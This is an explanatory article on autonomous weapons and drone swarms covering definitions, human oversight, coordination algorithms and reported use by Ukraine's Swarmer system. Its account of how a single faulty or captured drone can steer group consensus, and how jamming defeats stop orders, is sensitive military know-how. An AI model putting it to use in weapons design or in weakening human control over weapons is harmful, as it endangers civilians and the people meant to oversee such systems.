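# Autonomous coordination of military systems and the case for human oversight

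## What autonomy, coordination and human oversight mean in weapons

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Such weapons have existed for decades. They include warship guns that automatically detect and shoot down incoming missiles, and landmines, which explode when a vehicle or a person presses on them. Armed drones can now also coordinate, which means that several machines adjust their actions to one another to carry out a shared task, for instance by dividing up an area to search. A group that coordinates by exchanging information among its members, without a person steering each one, is called a swarm.

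Governments have debated autonomous weapons for more than ten years, mainly in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. They disagree mainly about human oversight, which means any arrangement in which a person sets limits on a system, approves its actions, watches it or can stop it. People on opposite sides often use the same words for quite different machines.

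### Two definitions of an autonomous weapon

The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons in the US armed forces, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Engaging a target means attacking it. The definition includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, as long as they can attack without further input. The previous version, from 2012, used the term "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new version dropped "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the change altered little. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War, as the administration now calls the defence secretary, 90 days to issue an updated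 directive.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, uses the same core definition. Its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines autonomous weapon systems as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. The paper explains that sensors measure heat, movement, shape, weight or radio signals, and the weapon strikes when the readings match a target profile, the set of sensor features that it treats as marking a target. A profile might be the infrared signature of one type of armoured vehicle. The person who activates the weapon therefore does not choose, and probably will not know, which object or person will trigger the strike, or exactly when and where, and this is the basis for most of the ICRC's concern.

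The ICRC classes mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense excludes them from its directive, along with cyber capabilities, although a mine would seem to meet its definition of an autonomous weapon. Neither body requires a weapon to use artificial intelligence to count as autonomous, and the ICRC explicitly says that rudimentary technology is enough. The ICRC also rejects the idea that weapons "decide" to attack, because in its view a person always makes that decision at launch, whatever the weapon does afterwards.

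Critics find this shared core too broad. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call it the "standard view" and point out that it covers landmines, missile interceptors and missiles that home on radar, and arguably even a chatbot that picks out people online and sends them propaganda. Narrower definitions have problems too. In 2017 the British Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and could then announce that it had no fully autonomous weapons. Taddeo and Blanchard proposed in 2022 that an autonomous weapon must at least be able to change its own internal states, and may also be able to change the rules by which it operates. Lundgren and Wood object that nobody could adequately test such a weapon, so no state could lawfully field it, and the definition therefore prejudges the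 debate about a ban. But Taddeo and Blanchard make rule-changing optional, and almost any guided missile changes its internal states in flight, which weakens this objection.

The British example is more telling because it shows how a definition can serve a political purpose. The broad definition is the better starting point for questions of oversight because it depends on what a person can still do. According to Lundgren and Wood, the CCW's expert group agreed on a similar definition for *lethal* autonomous weapons in 2026.

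### Autonomy belongs to functions

An attack consists of reaching the area, detecting objects, identifying them, selecting one to attack, and applying force. Software can perform any of these functions while people perform the rest. The ICRC holds that a weapon is not autonomous merely because it can navigate by itself or lock on to a target that a person has already defined.

The Department of Defense makes nearly the same distinction. Its semi-autonomous weapons may find, track and identify possible targets, bring them to an operator's attention, rank the ones selected, time the shot and steer themselves to the point of impact. The operator must still decide which individual targets or "specific target groups" to attack. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but all tanks of a given model do not.

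Whether a weapon meets the definition therefore does not depend on how sophisticated it is. A landmine cannot move or tell a tank from a school bus of the same weight, but it meets the definition because no person selects what it destroys. Some weapons have both an autonomous and a semi-autonomous mode, so the same machine can change category.

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that such uses should be distinguished, because a criticism of one type of system often does not apply to another. One of their categories is "last mile targeting", in which software completes an attack after a drone loses contact with its operator. This can happen in two ways that an observer on the ground could not tell apart. If the operator had already picked the target vehicle, the software only steers the drone to it. If the software must find a vehicle itself, it also selects the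 target, and the drone has become an autonomous weapon for the last part of its flight.

### In, on and out of the loop

Soldiers and diplomats commonly describe oversight by a person's place in the "loop", the sequence from finding a target to striking it. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the system attacks by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, no person can approve or stop an attack once the system is active.

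*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) matches these phrases to the American categories. Semi-autonomous weapons have a human in the loop, operator-supervised autonomous weapons have a human on the loop, and other autonomous weapons have a human out of the loop. The phrases are not official language, however. Before the 2023 revision, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, corrected the common belief that US policy requires a human in the loop (*DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*). The directive then in force neither used that phrase nor banned autonomous weapons. The policy and glossary sections of the 2023 text don't use the phrase either.

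The three labels are coarse. A pilot who fires a homing missile at a chosen ship is in the loop, because the pilot approved that attack, but may be unable to call the missile back. An operator on the loop may have a minute to cancel a strike, or too little time to do so.

It also matters which weapons the labels describe. According to the ICRC, operators supervise almost all of today's autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene. Armed forces typically use these weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and many are fixed in position. Mines are the exception, and armed forces have used them with much less restraint. Experience with a supervised gun on a ship's deck is of little use for judging a swarm that roams over a town.

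Approving and stopping strikes are in any case only two of the moments at which a person can act. In rough order of time, they are these:

- Design: engineers choose the sensors, the target profile and the controls. The Department of Defense asks for an interface that trained operators can readily understand, with clear procedures for switching functions on and off.
- Testing: evaluators try the hardware and software in realistic conditions, against an opponent who takes countermeasures, and lawyers review whether armed forces could use the weapon lawfully.
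- Mission orders: a commander decides to send this weapon, for a given purpose and against given targets.
- Limits of area and time: under US policy, a system that cannot complete an engagement within the intended area and period must break off or obtain more input from its operator. The ICRC wants a treaty to limit duration, area and scale.
- Approval of a strike: a person considers a particular target and permits or refuses the attack.
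- Abort: an operator overrides the system or deactivates it. A self-destruct mechanism can do part of this work when nobody is able to reach the weapon.
- Review afterwards: investigators establish what the weapon hit and why. US policy also calls for monitoring once a weapon is in service, and for new tests after changes to its software.

People disagree about whether human input before a weapon is in use counts as control. *Operationalising human control*, an article on the military education site Grounded Curiosity, argues that such input cannot replace control over the weapon in use. The article draws on a 2020 report by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which counts restrictions on a weapon's parameters of use, such as the type of target, among the necessary controls. A weapon could meet some of these without anyone approving its individual strikes, so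 the article's position is less strict than it may seem. US policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and does not tie that judgement to any single moment. Confining a weapon to an empty stretch of sea may well protect civilians better than a tired operator who can cancel strikes, but that advantage could disappear if a fishing boat enters the area.

### Coordination and autonomy come apart

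Both definitions of autonomy depend on who selects the target, while coordination depends on whether machines respond to one another. Four cases show how autonomy and coordination combine.

A lone homing missile does not coordinate with other systems. Some types lock on to a target only after launch, with no further help from the crew. The Department of Defense still calls such a missile semi-autonomous if the crew follows procedures that maximize the chance that only the operator's chosen targets will be in view when the seeker switches on. Without that prior choice, even a single munition is an autonomous weapon. Tan cites an early example, the Harpy, an Israeli munition that flies over an area until it detects a radar and then dives into it.

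In the simplest drone light shows, a designer uses software to compute the flight paths of hundreds of drones before take-off, and each drone follows its own timetable using satellite navigation. The drones don't need to react to one another, so the show is not evidence that they could rearrange themselves if a third of them failed. Footage of many military drones flying in neat formation is not, by itself, evidence of that ability either.

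A swarm can divide tasks among its members but wait for human approval to strike. The members share sensor data, assign search areas and propose targets, and an operator approves or rejects each attack. Even if the members coordinate entirely on their own, a person selects the targets, so the swarm is semi-autonomous in US terms and falls outside the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon.

Real weapons fit this description less neatly. Tan writes that Altius drones can coordinate and strike without human input but reportedly wait for a person's approval. The US definition depends on what a weapon *can* do, so waiting for approval does not settle whether the drones count as autonomous. The Department of Defense applies its rules on senior approval to weapons that have both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. The only difference between such a swarm and one that strikes without approval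 may be a setting and an order.

A swarm that acts without waiting for human approval is both coordinated and autonomous, and the combination makes it harder to oversee. The ICRC warns that complex swarms may show emergent behaviour, meaning group behaviour that arises from how the members interact. A commander could then predict an attack's effects only as probabilities, and the ICRC doubts that this is enough to direct the attack as the law requires.

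Tan describes how a swarm could enter this condition in mid-flight. A brigade launches it at a particular tank formation that scouts detected 20 minutes earlier, which seems to qualify as a specific target group. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. Tan argues that if the swarm then hunts single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, the chain of human judgement has arguably broken, and it is unclear how the commander would be held responsible for an unlawful strike. This can happen without any change in the software, because the formation a person selected is no longer there.

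### Three questions, and three senses of "necessary"

Whether machines can coordinate without people is a question about capability, and one successful flight can answer it.

It is much harder to establish whether they do so reliably, because that requires a failure rate measured under conditions like those of war. The Department of Defense lists jamming, decoys, false signals, coding errors and unanticipated situations among the causes of failure, and success on a test range is weak evidence of how a system will handle most of them. Someone must also decide how much failure is acceptable, which engineering alone cannot determine. The directive describes minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives.

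Whether people should allow such coordination in the use of force is a question of law and ethics. Reliability does not settle it, since a reliable swarm might still be objectionable and an unreliable one might be tolerable if it can hit only other machines. People often use evidence about one question to answer another. Video of drones dividing targets among themselves does not prove that they could do so under jamming. A record of accidents, taken alone, supports a ban only until engineers fix the cause.

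The claim that human oversight is "necessary" is just as vague. It can mean that armed forces need oversight to win, because operators catch mistakes, keep fire away from their own troops and call off attacks that no longer serve a purpose. This claim about results may be false in some battles, since a crew that had to approve every shot could lose its ship to a salvo of missiles. US policy already allows for such cases. Supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against fast or massed attacks by objects such as missiles do not need special senior approval.

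The claim that human oversight is necessary can also mean that the law requires it, even if it puts an army at a disadvantage. The ICRC argues that international humanitarian law, which governs how armed conflict is fought, presupposes human judgement suited to the particular context. Or the claim can mean that oversight is a moral duty, which would hold even if the weapon never erred and no treaty mentioned it. In each sense, the claim is incomplete until its author specifies when humans must exercise oversight. A government can accept that the law requires testing and limits on where a weapon operates, but deny that it requires human approval of each strike.

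## How machines coordinate without a central controller

Most of the theory behind drone swarms is public, and much of it comes from civilian work on computer animation, sensor networks and vehicle fleets. Under decentralised control, each machine decides from local information, and no single computer or person directs the group. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (Rodriguez, Koenig and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reasons for choosing decentralised control. A central planner can find the best overall plan, but it is a single point of failure, scales poorly and is sensitive to communication delays.

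Suppose a rescue service sends several drones to find a missing hiker. The drones can use simple movement rules to avoid hitting one another, a method called consensus to agree on an estimate of where the hiker is, and auctions to divide up the search area. Engineers can also train the drones in simulation, and the learned behaviour may replace some or all of these methods.

### Local movement rules

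*Flocks, Herds, and Schools* (Reynolds, 1987) simulated flocks of birds for computer animation without scripting any bird's path or giving any bird a plan for the whole flock. Each simulated bird followed three rules, in decreasing order of priority: avoid collisions with nearby flockmates, match their velocity, and stay close to them. The first rule uses only positions, and the second uses only speed and heading. Two birds with the same speed and heading keep their distance, so velocity matching prevents most collisions before they are imminent. The third rule stops the flock from dispersing.

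A drone could follow such rules using its own cameras or radar, so this kind of coordination can continue if radio contact is lost. It also takes little computation if each machine tracks only a few neighbours. Reynolds's program compared every bird with every other, so a flock ten times larger needed about a hundred times the computation. He noted that the size of real flocks and schools is not limited in this way, since schools of migrating herring can stretch for 17 miles.

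The rules do not specify where a flock should go or record which ground it has covered, and the designer controls the result only indirectly. Reynolds wrote that he had spent a lot of time trying to correct flocks that did not move as intended, a harmless case of the emergent behaviour that worries the ICRC. He also found the success of his simulations hard to measure objectively, and relied partly on viewers recognising them as flocks. Later researchers developed flocking algorithms with mathematical guarantees by treating velocity matching as a consensus problem.

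### Consensus

A consensus algorithm lets the members of a network agree on a common value while each exchanges information only with its neighbours. *Consensus problems in networks of agents with switching topology and time-delays* (Olfati-Saber and Murray) analysed such algorithms for networks whose links change or carry messages late. *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray, 2007) later set out the general theory.

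Suppose three search aircraft fly in a line up a valley. Each has picked up a faint phone signal and estimated how many kilometres up the valley the hiker is. Aircraft 1 has an estimate of 2, Aircraft 2 has 4 and Aircraft 3 has 12. Aircraft 2 can exchange messages with both of the others, but Aircraft 1 and Aircraft 3 are out of each other's range. In each round, every aircraft changes its estimate by one third of the difference between itself and each neighbour:

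$$x_i(k+1) = x_i(k) + \epsilon \sum_{j \in N_i} \left( x_j(k) - x_i(k) \right)$$

Here $x_i(k)$ is aircraft $i$'s estimate after round $k$, $N_i$ is the set of its neighbours, and $\epsilon$ is the step size, in this case 1/3. For Aircraft 2, the estimate after the first round is 4 + (2 − 4)/3 + (12 − 4)/3 = 6.

| Round | Aircraft 1 | Aircraft 2 | Aircraft 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 4 | 12 |
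| 1 | 2.67 | 6 | 9.33 |
| 2 | 3.78 | 6 | 8.22 |
| 3 | 4.52 | 6 | 7.48 |
| 10 | 5.91 | 6 | 6.09 |

The estimates converge on 6, the average of the starting values. In every exchange, one aircraft's estimate rises by as much as the other's falls, so the sum stays at 18. The estimates keep changing as long as any two neighbours differ, so they can settle only when all three are equal. No aircraft needs to collect all the numbers or have a count of the aircraft.

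An aircraft can overcorrect if its step is too large. Olfati-Saber and colleagues prove that the estimates converge when the step is smaller than one divided by the largest number of neighbours any member has. Aircraft 2 has two neighbours, so any step below one half is safe. With a step of 1, Aircraft 2's estimate would go from 4 to 10, then to −2, then to 22, and the swings would keep growing.

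The shape of the network determines how fast the estimates converge. In this line of three, the remaining error shrinks by a third each round, and all the estimates are within 0.1 of the average after ten rounds. Long chains are much slower, but a few long-range links speed up convergence considerably. In a network of 1,000 members, each linked only to its ten nearest neighbours, rewiring some links at random can raise the standard measure of convergence speed more than 1,500-fold.

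The same rule can keep aircraft in formation. Each aircraft adds a fixed offset when it compares its position with its neighbour's, so it might settle 50 metres to the neighbour's left instead of at the same point.

The group can agree on an inaccurate estimate. If Aircraft 3 has picked up an echo from a cliff, the hiker is probably near kilometre 3, and the group has averaged a good estimate with a bad one. Averaging can also send the search to a place that none of the evidence supports, such as kilometre 6 when the hiker must be near either kilometre 3 or kilometre 12.

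### Lost links and faulty members

If the link between Aircraft 2 and Aircraft 3 fails at the start, Aircraft 1 and Aircraft 2 settle on 3, and Aircraft 3 stays at 12. A network split into separate parts cannot reach agreement unless its members already agreed. If the link fails after the first round instead, the pair settles on 4.33 and Aircraft 3 stays at 9.33, so the outcome depends on when the failure happens. In both cases, Aircraft 1 receives normal messages throughout, and its estimate converges as usual.

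A temporary break does less harm because the estimates of 3, 3 and 12 still add up to 18, so the group moves to 6 when the link returns. The review *Synchronization in complex networks* (2008) gives Olfati-Saber and Murray's condition for networks that keep changing. The members converge on the average if, at every moment, messages can travel from any member to any other and each member's incoming links carry the same total weight as its outgoing links.

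When a message gets through in only one direction, the total of the estimates can change. Suppose that in the first round Aircraft 3 receives Aircraft 2's estimate, but Aircraft 2 does not receive Aircraft 3's estimate of 12. The estimates become 2.67, 3.33 and 9.33, which add up to 15.33 instead of 18. Even if every later message gets through, all three aircraft settle on 5.11 instead of the correct average of 6. Because they agree, the error cannot be detected from their final estimates alone.

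Late messages can also prevent agreement, because each aircraft then corrects for differences that may no longer exist. For the continuous version of the rule, the review gives the longest tolerable delay as $\pi / (2\lambda_N)$, where $\lambda_N$ depends on the pattern of links. The limit is about 0.52 time units for three aircraft in a line, where $\lambda_N$ is 3, and about 0.16 for ten aircraft that are all linked to one another, where $\lambda_N$ is 10. Extra links speed up agreement but can also make it less tolerant of delay, unless the designer slows the corrections.

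A faulty member can do more damage than a missing one. If Aircraft 3's estimate is stuck at 12, the other two aircraft keep moving their estimates towards it, and the whole group drifts to 12. *Probabilistically Resilient Multi-Robot Informative Path Planning* (2022) states that a single robot can drive the group to any value by holding its own value constant. An enemy who captured one aircraft could do this deliberately. An operator could also steer the whole group by setting one aircraft's value, and the basic rule does not distinguish the operator from the enemy.

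One defence against faulty machines is a filter called W-MSR (weighted mean subsequence reduced). The designer chooses F, the number of faulty machines to guard against. In each round, every machine discards up to F of the highest values above its own and up to F of the lowest values below its own, then averages what remains. According to *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017), the machines do not need to know the layout of the network or which machines are faulty.

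With F set to 1, this filter prevents the line of three aircraft from reaching agreement. Aircraft 1 receives only the 4 and discards it. Aircraft 2 discards both the 2 and the 12, so neither aircraft's estimate ever changes. This would happen even if Aircraft 3 worked perfectly. *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022) describes the same problem in groups where robots have too few neighbours.

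A link between Aircraft 1 and Aircraft 3 solves this problem. Aircraft 1 now receives 4 and 12, discards the 12 and moves towards 4. Aircraft 2 stays at 4, so the two healthy aircraft agree despite the fault. However, the filter also discards an unusual value when it is right. If Aircraft 3 is healthy and is the only one with a clear view of the hiker, it too moves to 4, and the group loses its best information.

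Adding links does not always help. Two clusters of drones can disagree for ever if every drone has many links inside its own cluster but only one to the other. With F set to 1, each drone discards the single outside value whenever the clusters disagree. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) therefore uses a stricter requirement than the number of links. If each drone may have one faulty neighbour, it is enough that, for any two separate groups of drones, at least one group contains a drone with three or more links outside that group. A designer can guarantee this in a fixed sensor network, but doing so is much harder for aircraft that move, lose contact and crash.

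### Auctions for tasks

Dividing up the ground requires the drones to settle on different answers. Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, solved this by combining an auction with consensus on who has won. Their simpler algorithm gives each drone one task, while the consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA) lets each drone take several. CBBA repeats these steps until nothing changes:

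1. Each drone calculates how much every available task would add to the value of its current plan. It adds the most valuable task for which its bid beats the highest bid it knows of, and continues until its bundle is full.
2. Neighbouring drones exchange their lists of the highest bids and the winning bidders.
3. Each drone updates its list. If another drone has outbid it for a task, it drops that task and every task it added afterwards, because it calculated their values on the assumption that it would do the lost task too.

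Suppose two drones must search two areas and each can take only one. The values below combine the chance of finding the hiker there with the time the drone would need:

| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Drone 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Drone 2 | 9 | 1 |

Both drones first bid for area A. Drone 1 wins with 10 against 9, so Drone 2 takes area B for a value of 1. The total is 11. If Drone 1 had taken B and Drone 2 had taken A, the total would have been 18. The auction produces the lower total because it accepts the highest single bid first, regardless of what that leaves for the other drone.

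Choi and colleagues proved that their algorithms reach an assignment without conflicts, and that under their assumptions its total value is at least half that of the best possible assignment. In the example, the auction achieves 61%. The limit is easiest to explain when each drone takes one task. Giving area A to Drone 1 rules out giving A to Drone 2 or B to Drone 1. Neither alternative can be worth more than 10, or the auction would have chosen it first, so a gain of 10 can displace at most 20. The total can fall almost to half of the best possible value. If the two values of 9 were 9.99 and the value of 1 were 0, the auction would achieve 10 out of 19.98.

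The guarantee holds only if a drone never scores a task higher because it has already taken on others. Search areas often meet this condition, since a drone that has already flown far has less fuel and time for the next area. The condition fails if two photographs from different angles are worth more together than separately. *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* (2026), which applies CBBA to satellites, uses scores that do not strictly meet the condition, so it adjusts the bids to preserve convergence. Running the algorithm to its normal stopping point would also take too long for the satellites to schedule their observations.

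The guarantee also applies only to the scores the drones bid. If a bad map makes every drone overrate area A, the auction can divide the work perfectly according to those wrong scores.

Later methods do better in some settings. *Decentralizing Coordination in Open Vehicle Fleets for Scalable and Dynamic Task Allocation* (2024) cites a decentralised algorithm that guarantees 63% of the best value when extra tasks never reduce the total and each adds less than the one before. CBBA's guarantee applies to maximising total value. Other methods suit the goal of minimising the team's total travel, for which Rodriguez and colleagues point out that guarantees are considerably weaker. In 4,000 simulated worlds with 5 to 20 robots, they compared CBBA with their own algorithm, in which robots bid for groups of nearby tasks. CBBA reached a median of 81–84% of the best possible result, and their algorithm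 reached about 97%. Every simulated robot could communicate directly with every other, so the comparison does not show how either method would perform over poor radio links.

Poor links can make the auction fail. If Drone 1 and Drone 2 cannot exchange bids, both fly to area A and no drone searches area B. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (Lott and Honary, 2026) cites earlier tests in which a version of CBBA designed for irregular communication left tasks unassigned or gave one task to several robots when messages were lost. Lott and Honary then compared six allocation methods in a simulation where four robots visit ten known targets on a grid. They ran it with perfect communication and with 24 kinds of impaired communication, in which messages were lost at random, in bursts or depending on distance.

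When the robots had to agree on a full allocation before moving, two methods remained viable and stable in every condition. The tested version of CBBA and two other methods lost stability or viability as communication worsened. In one of the robust methods, each robot predicts what its teammates will do. In the other, DMCHBA, each robot builds its own table of every robot's costs and solves the whole assignment problem itself. In the hiker search, two drones with the full table would both calculate the 18-point split and would not need to bid.

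This approach depends on the tables matching. Suppose an outdated message leads Drone 2 to list Drone 1's value for area B as 1 instead of 9. Drone 2 then calculates that it should take B itself, for a total of 11. Drone 1, which has the correct table, also takes B. Area A goes unsearched, even though each drone solved the problem correctly using its own table.

Lott and Honary's benchmark is also easier than a real flight would be, because the messages that prevented collisions always got through, even when other messages did not. False messages are also a harder problem than missing ones. As described, the auction doesn't check whether a bid is accurate or whether the winner can do the work, so a faulty drone that bids 1,000 for every area could win a whole bundle of areas and search none of them.

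### Why the best plan is out of reach

The hiker example has only two possible assignments, so anyone can find the better one. In general, finding the best way to divide bundles of tasks is NP-hard, as *Varying Bundle Size Reactive Multi-Task Assignment using Selective Cost Estimation* (2026) notes. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves every large case of such a problem quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The paper's method is a compromise in which each robot estimates its own costs and a central program makes the final assignment.

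The problem becomes harder still when the drones do not know the full situation and cannot share everything they observe. Researchers model this case as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. The world is in some state, which each drone may see only in part. At each step, every drone receives its own observation and chooses an action, and the actions together determine the next state and a shared reward. A plan must specify what each drone will do after every possible sequence of its own observations.

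The number of such plans grows extremely fast with the number of steps. Suppose two drones each receive one of two signals per step, "heat" or "no heat", and then choose between two actions. Over three steps, each drone needs an instruction for each of 14 possible signal histories, which allows 16,384 plans per drone and about 268 million joint plans. Over five steps, there are about 2 × 10³⁷ joint plans.

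A problem with many possible plans may still be easy to solve if a method can avoid checking them all. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that planning for two or more decision-makers over a limited number of steps is complete for the class NEXP, which contains problems whose solutions can take exponentially long even to verify. No algorithm can therefore solve every case in polynomial time, meaning time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. The result dates from the early 2000s, and *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) still uses it as a reference point for planning with several decision-makers.

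The proof uses a puzzle about covering a grid with tiles so that neighbouring tiles match. Two players each learn the position of one square and must name a tile for it, without knowing the other player's square. They lose a point if the two tiles could not belong to the same valid pattern. To guarantee that they never lose a point, both players must memorise the same valid tiling of the entire grid. On a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 squares, telling the players their two positions takes only 40 steps, but their plan must cover more than a million squares. Deciding whether a perfect plan exists is therefore as hard as deciding whether the whole grid can be tiled.

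The problem is easier with a single planner, which can summarise everything observed so far as a set of probabilities and plan from there. Two drones with different observations have no common summary, so each has to allow for what the other may have seen and how the other will act on it.

Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, showed that some versions of the problem have efficient exact solutions when the drones' movements and observations do not affect one another and the team has a suitable goal. Search drones in separate valleys come close to this case. They also found that allowing the decision-makers to communicate does not reduce the worst-case difficulty in any of the classes they examined. Drones that shared every observation instantly and freely could act as one planner, but messages take time and may use limited resources, so in the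 worst case the drones must also plan when sending one is worthwhile.

These worst-case results rule out a general method that always finds the best plan quickly, but they do not prevent a team from finding a good plan for an ordinary search. Practical systems therefore accept plans that may not be the best. They plan a few steps ahead and then replan, keep a current estimate instead of a full history, treat a rough map as correct, or accept the first division of tasks that causes no conflict.

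### Policies trained together and run separately

Engineers can also let a computer find the rules. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in a simulator and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. For groups, a common method is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, a program called a critic has access to every drone's position, observations and actions, and estimates how well the group is doing. It uses these estimates to adjust each drone's policy, the function that turns the drone's own observations into actions. Before flight, the engineers discard the critic and load the policies onto the drones.

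The two-area search shows why the critic is useful. If the drones have settled with Drone 1 in area A and Drone 2 in area B, the arrangement is worth 11. If only Drone 1 switches, nobody searches A and the total falls to 9. If only Drone 2 switches, the total falls to 10. Drones that learn one at a time would therefore stay where they are, although switching together would raise the total to 18. Game theorists call such an arrangement a Nash equilibrium. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* notes that potential games, which include games where all players share one reward, always have a Nash equilibrium, but that equilibrium may not be the best arrangement. A critic that evaluates the drones' choices jointly can learn that it is better for both to switch.

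The critic has four combinations to evaluate with two drones and two areas, but ten billion with ten drones and ten areas, so it has to generalise from a small sample. This is one reason learned policies usually lack a guarantee like the auction's 50%. However, most of their computation takes place before the flight, so a small onboard computer can react quickly. Training may also produce useful behaviour that no engineer would have written down. But good results in training are weak evidence of what the drones will do if the radio fails in a way the simulator never reproduced, or if half the team is missing.

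Learning can also replace just one part of an older method. Rodriguez and colleagues describe AI-CBBA, a variant of CBBA that uses a neural network when drones build their bundles and leaves the rest of the auction unchanged. It reduced the average distance travelled as the number of tasks grew. This design is attractive because the drones still agree on the winners by explicit rules, although the guarantee would hold only if the network's scores also met the auction's conditions. It is less clear how fully learned allocation compares under bad communication, since all six methods in Lott and Honary's 2026 benchmark are non-learning.

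### Language models and group tasks

Each of these methods needs tasks defined in precise terms, such as coordinates, values and time limits. Researchers have recently begun to use large language models to translate ordinary speech into these terms. An operator might say, "Search both banks of the river, leave the road until last, and keep one drone high up to relay messages." The model turns this into a list of search areas, a rule about their order and a special role for one drone. An auction or a learned policy can then distribute the work.

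The language model interprets the order, and an auction algorithm divides the resulting tasks among the drones. The model might leave out one bank of the river or treat the instruction about the road as a suggestion, in which case the auction would divide the wrong tasks even if it worked correctly. Software can check that every area lies inside the permitted zone and that every drone can reach its tasks, but it cannot easily check whether the task list matches what the operator meant. A person can check that before launch by reviewing the list on a map, although this becomes harder if the model keeps rewriting the tasks during the flight.

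### Solved, approximated and dependent on communication

Proven methods let machines average their estimates and divide a known list of tasks without conflict, provided the machines are working and their network is connected. Flocking is also well understood, and it needs the least communication of the three because machines can observe their neighbours directly.

Methods for dividing tasks among machines approximate the best division. They include auctions that guarantee a minimum quality of result and learned policies that have performed well in simulation. Planning with partial information is approximate for a more fundamental reason, because no fast method can always find the best plan.

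Any result that requires the whole group to agree depends on communication, including an order to stop. Olfati-Saber and Murray also studied a rule by which every member adopts the largest value it receives. A stop order can spread in the same way, with 0 for "continue" and 1 for "stop". In the line of three aircraft, an order given to Aircraft 1 reaches Aircraft 3 after two rounds. If the link to Aircraft 3 is down, the order never arrives. A faulty aircraft could also halt the whole group by sending a false 1.

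Designers therefore have to decide in advance what a machine does when it loses contact with its operator. If it aborts, an enemy can end the mission by jamming the radio, but if it carries on, the same jamming prevents the operator from stopping it.

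## What autonomous coordination has achieved in trials and in combat

The United States flew large groups of coordinating drones years before any army reported using them in war. In late 2016, F-18 fighter jets released about 100 small, unarmed drones called Perdix over a test range. The Pentagon announced that the drones had made decisions collectively and adapted their formation in flight. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a 2026 commentary from the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, explains how such flights became possible. A decade before the Perdix test, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology needed weeks to plan experiments with a few drones, which depended on a computer on the ground. A 2007 study predicted that nobody would reliably control more than five vehicles at once. That changed after 2015, when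 the chip company Nvidia released a computer, used in the Perdix drones, that was small enough for a drone to process images on board.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, then tested coordination in mock towns. Its OFFSET programme (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), which held its last field trial in 2021, aimed to let a small infantry unit direct up to 250 flying and driving robots among buildings. An operator gave the group a task, such as surrounding a building, and software chose which robots would carry it out. Neither programme involved live weapons or a real enemy.

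### Swarmer's small teams in Ukraine

The best-documented combat use involves much smaller groups. Swarmer, a Ukrainian-American company, makes software that links several drones so they can share tasks. The Decoder's *Ukraine now uses AI-controlled drone swarms against Russian targets in military operations* relays a Wall Street Journal report on its use. In a typical mission, a reconnaissance drone maps a route to a Russian position and two drones with explosives follow. A person marks the area and, once the group has found a target, authorises the attack. The drones determine among themselves which of them strikes and when, and if one drops out, the others take over its tasks. Ukrainian sources counted more than a hundred missions, usually with three to eight drones. Swarmer has tested the software with up to 25.

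*Drone Swarms Go to War*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how the bombers divide the work. Each one times its attack according to its distance from the target, its remaining battery power and its stock of bombs, which can number 25. The bombers keep attacking until they detect that the target is destroyed. An auction could combine these three quantities into a bid, but neither article identifies the algorithm. Two bombers can divide the work in so few ways that almost any method would do. These missions are therefore weak evidence of how well such methods work in large groups. Swarmer designed the software for up to 690 drones, but when the article appeared the company was still preparing a test with 100.

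Russian jamming is probably a harder problem for these teams than dividing the work. Each drone navigates independently, and the operator can transmit to the group only once a minute, which gives the enemy less to interfere with. The operator can also abort a mission, but if the one-minute limit applies to that order, the drones could continue for most of a minute before receiving it.

The Decoder attributes the mission count to Ukrainian sources in general, while *Drone Swarms Go to War* quotes an officer whose own unit had used the software more than 100 times, so both figures may come from one unit. Neither article gives a hit rate, the number of drones lost or a comparison with ordinary pilots. The clearest measured benefit is the saving in labour. A strike that used to need nine people now needs three: a planner, a navigator and a drone pilot.

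Even the starting date is unclear. Alex Fink, who runs Swarmer's American side, told the news agency AFP that soldiers had used early versions in combat since April 2024 (The Standard, *Sci-fi or battlefield reality?*). The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* puts the first success in September 2025. The Wall Street Journal published its report that month, so the later date may only reflect when the news came out.

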